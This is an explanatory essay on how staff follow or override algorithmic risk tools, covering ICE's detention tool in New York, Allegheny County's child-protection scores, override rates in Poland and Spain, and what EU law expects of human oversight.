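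This also explains how removing a recommendation that staff usually rejected could make a difference. Before the change, they overrode "release" well over half the time, but they almost never overrode "detain". Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and staff follow it for 40 of them. If the tool recommends detention for the same 100 people instead, and staff release 2 of them anyway, 38 more people are in detention. (The 40 and the 2 are invented, but the real pattern was of this kind.)

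The tool still calculated risk levels after June 2017, so ICE could identify low-risk people, but in New York the agency hardly ever acted on that information.

### When the staff steer the tool

According to Koulish and Evans, the staff also influenced the designers. ICE judged its tool partly by how often supervisors overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to drop recommendations that supervisors disliked. For people rated a low danger, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release.

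Agreement with the tool can rise without any decision changing, so the figures from June onwards do not, on their own, show that the staff had become obedient. Suppose officers release 5 people in every 100, all of them among the 20 for whom the tool recommends release. They agree with the tool in 85 cases. If the tool now recommends detention for all 100 and the officers still release the same 5, agreement rises to 95.

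Hausman's estimate shows that some decisions changed, so this can't be the full explanation at ICE. The designers seem to have moved the tool towards what many supervisors already wanted, and the new default then led staff to detain some people they would otherwise have released.

### What followed in New York

Changing the decisions back has been much harder than changing the software. ICE settled the case in 2022 and agreed to consider each person individually. According to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by the Bronx Defenders, who represented the detainees, the settlement also required training, written assessments and regular reports to the detainees' lawyers.

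City Limits, a New York news site, reports that from March 2022 to February 2025 only 0.8% of covered cases ended in release and 0.4% in bond. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice had outlasted the administration that removed "release" from the tool. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the detainees' lawyers alleged in March 2025 that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody since January 2024, a detention rate of 99.8%. (One release at that rate implies only about 500 cases.)

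In August 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE had breached the settlement and ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by one day for each day the office failed to comply. A month earlier, ICE had issued new national guidance on its authority to detain, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes as eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants. An agency that can issue such guidance can increase detention without a risk tool.

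### Allegheny County's wrong scores

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also work under supervisors, and they overrode their tool far more often. When someone phones the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether each will be reported to the hotline again, and the screen shows the highest score across all the children and both predictions.

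The original tool labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for removal. A call worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

A fault then created something like an experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incorrect facts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data ran to December 2017, and they excluded cases in which the law required an investigation.

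| Group of cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have earned the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Had the label on screen | 66% |
| Had the label on screen by mistake | 57% |

The tool influenced which reports staff investigated. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after adopting it, but shifted towards those with high scores. Workers still declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory, although each refusal needed approval.

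The workers also followed the label less often when it was wrong (57% of the time) than when it was right (66%). The difference is fairly modest, and most families labeled by mistake were still investigated. We can't tell how many of those investigations the mistake caused, because the workers might have investigated many of the same families anyway.

Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Their suspicions were usually sound, since after a visit the county opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and 15% of the others.

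The data may make the staff's judgment look better than it was. Some recalculated scores differed from the original ones only because the county's records had changed since the call, for example about who had harmed the child. If an investigation itself updated the record, investigated cases would tend to look as if their first score had been too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have mattered less than the faulty queries, but they can't rule this out completely.

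They think the staff did well partly because staff could look up the family's records, where the correct facts were still visible. The workers had also learned the job before there was a score, so new staff who have always worked with one might do worse. These figures describe the first version of the tool, which the county has since revised.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

Officials in some European systems almost never override the computer's recommendation. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked a series of questions, the computer assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed the profile in fewer than 1% of cases.

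Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. RisCanvi rates prisoners in Catalonia for the risk of further violence and other outcomes, and informs decisions about leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that prison staff departed from its rating 3.2% of the time.

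| System | Reported overrides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Polish unemployment profiles | Under 1% | Abolished in 2019 |
| VioGén | About 5% | The Interior Ministry introduced a new version in 2025 |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | The figure dates from 2021 |
| Allegheny's mandatory label | 34% | The figure covers 2016 and 2017 |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems by influence. Allegheny's covers only cases with the strongest label, while the others cover all results. VioGén's rules let officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the level is too high can't record that disagreement. In Poland, the clerk typed in the answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could in principle have recorded a doubtful answer differently, and no override would have appeared in the data.

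The officials may also have agreed with the tools for good reasons, or wanted the same outcomes anyway. The judge in Dane County agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. The three European figures have no similar comparison, so a 95% agreement rate could reflect strong influence or almost none.

Still, the Polish case shows signs of pressure. Jędrzej Niklas wrote for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks rarely changed a profile because they lacked time, feared trouble with supervisors and believed the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held in 2018 that a statute had to set out what data the system collected, and the government then scrapped the profiles.

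### What separates an official from a judge

Time probably matters less than it first appears. Officials with heavy caseloads have little time, but bail judges don't have much either. Kentucky's judges decided by phone in a few minutes, and hearings in the mid-Atlantic city lasted less than five. Allegheny's call workers did have access to the underlying records, and enough time to read at least some of them.

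Requiring officials to justify an override makes a clearer difference, although the burden varies. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation and set money bail by saying "flight risk", whereas a call worker in Allegheny had to persuade a supervisor.

Supervision and job security often jointly affect how freely officials depart from recommendations. Nobody reviews a bail judge's every decision the next morning, and it is hard to dismiss a judge for ignoring a score, though elected judges do have to worry about voters. An ICE officer or a Polish clerk has a boss who may notice and judge such a departure. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers virtually never overrode recommendations to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they so rarely did.

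That can't be the full explanation, because the same staff freely overrode recommendations to release. A dependent official is guided less by the tool than by what he or she thinks the agency wants. A recommendation that matches those wishes is very hard to resist, but when it conflicts with them, as at ICE before June 2017, staff may reject it more often than a judge would. In Allegheny, supervisors seem to have been willing to approve many departures, and the approval rule left workers with a good deal of freedom.

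Supervisors may matter more than the algorithm to a designer who wants to steer decisions. In its complaint in the Velesaca case, the New York Civil Liberties Union alleged that the New York office treated recommendations to detain as effectively binding, and that when the tool referred a case to a supervisor instead, the supervisor almost always ordered detention (NYCLU, 2020).

### When a score counts as a decision

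In European law, it has begun to matter how much influence advice has, and not only who signs the decision. A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score was such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to give the applicant a proper explanation, because the bank didn't have the formula and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision.

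The ruling doesn't ban such scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed to them, provided there are safeguards. A separate directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police and criminal courts when they work on criminal cases.

"Draws strongly" is a claim about cause, but the evidence for it will usually show only that decisions agree with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. That is fairly convincing evidence of influence when a bank knows little else about an applicant. A prison team's 97% agreement with RisCanvi would be much weaker evidence if the team had watched the inmate for years, because it could have reached the same judgment without the tool.

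The EU's AI Act instead regulates the human's role. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

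The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does, and deciding on access to public benefits. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses discussed here, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, a simple table of points that officials wrote by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and ICE's tool closely resembled such a table.

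### Can human oversight do what these laws expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to check government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do this, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions worse. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they let agencies justify adopting doubtful tools by citing a safeguard that largely doesn't work, and frontline officials take the blame when something goes wrong.

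Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the proposal. In Xu's model, always leaving decisions to a human can be worse than automating them, which is another reason to ask for evidence for the oversight.

The best reply to the first criticism comes from Allegheny. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can limit the damage from the errors any system will sometimes make. Full automation would have acted on every wrong score. Their study shows that Green's claim is too broad if it means that officials can't catch errors. But it doesn't show that oversight will work where staff lack the records, experience and freedom that Allegheny's staff had. Green's proposal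 would force an agency to find out whether oversight would work there, so the study supports the proposal better than it supports the criticism behind it.

The second criticism fits ICE well. When asked about the missing "release" option, its spokesman said that officers always made the final decision. In court, the government argued that this was "the hallmark of a discretionary, individualized decision". ICE officers could disregard the recommendation, and so had most of what Article 14 requires on that point. Hellerstein looked at the outcomes instead, and ruled that ICE couldn't credibly dispute what its own data showed.
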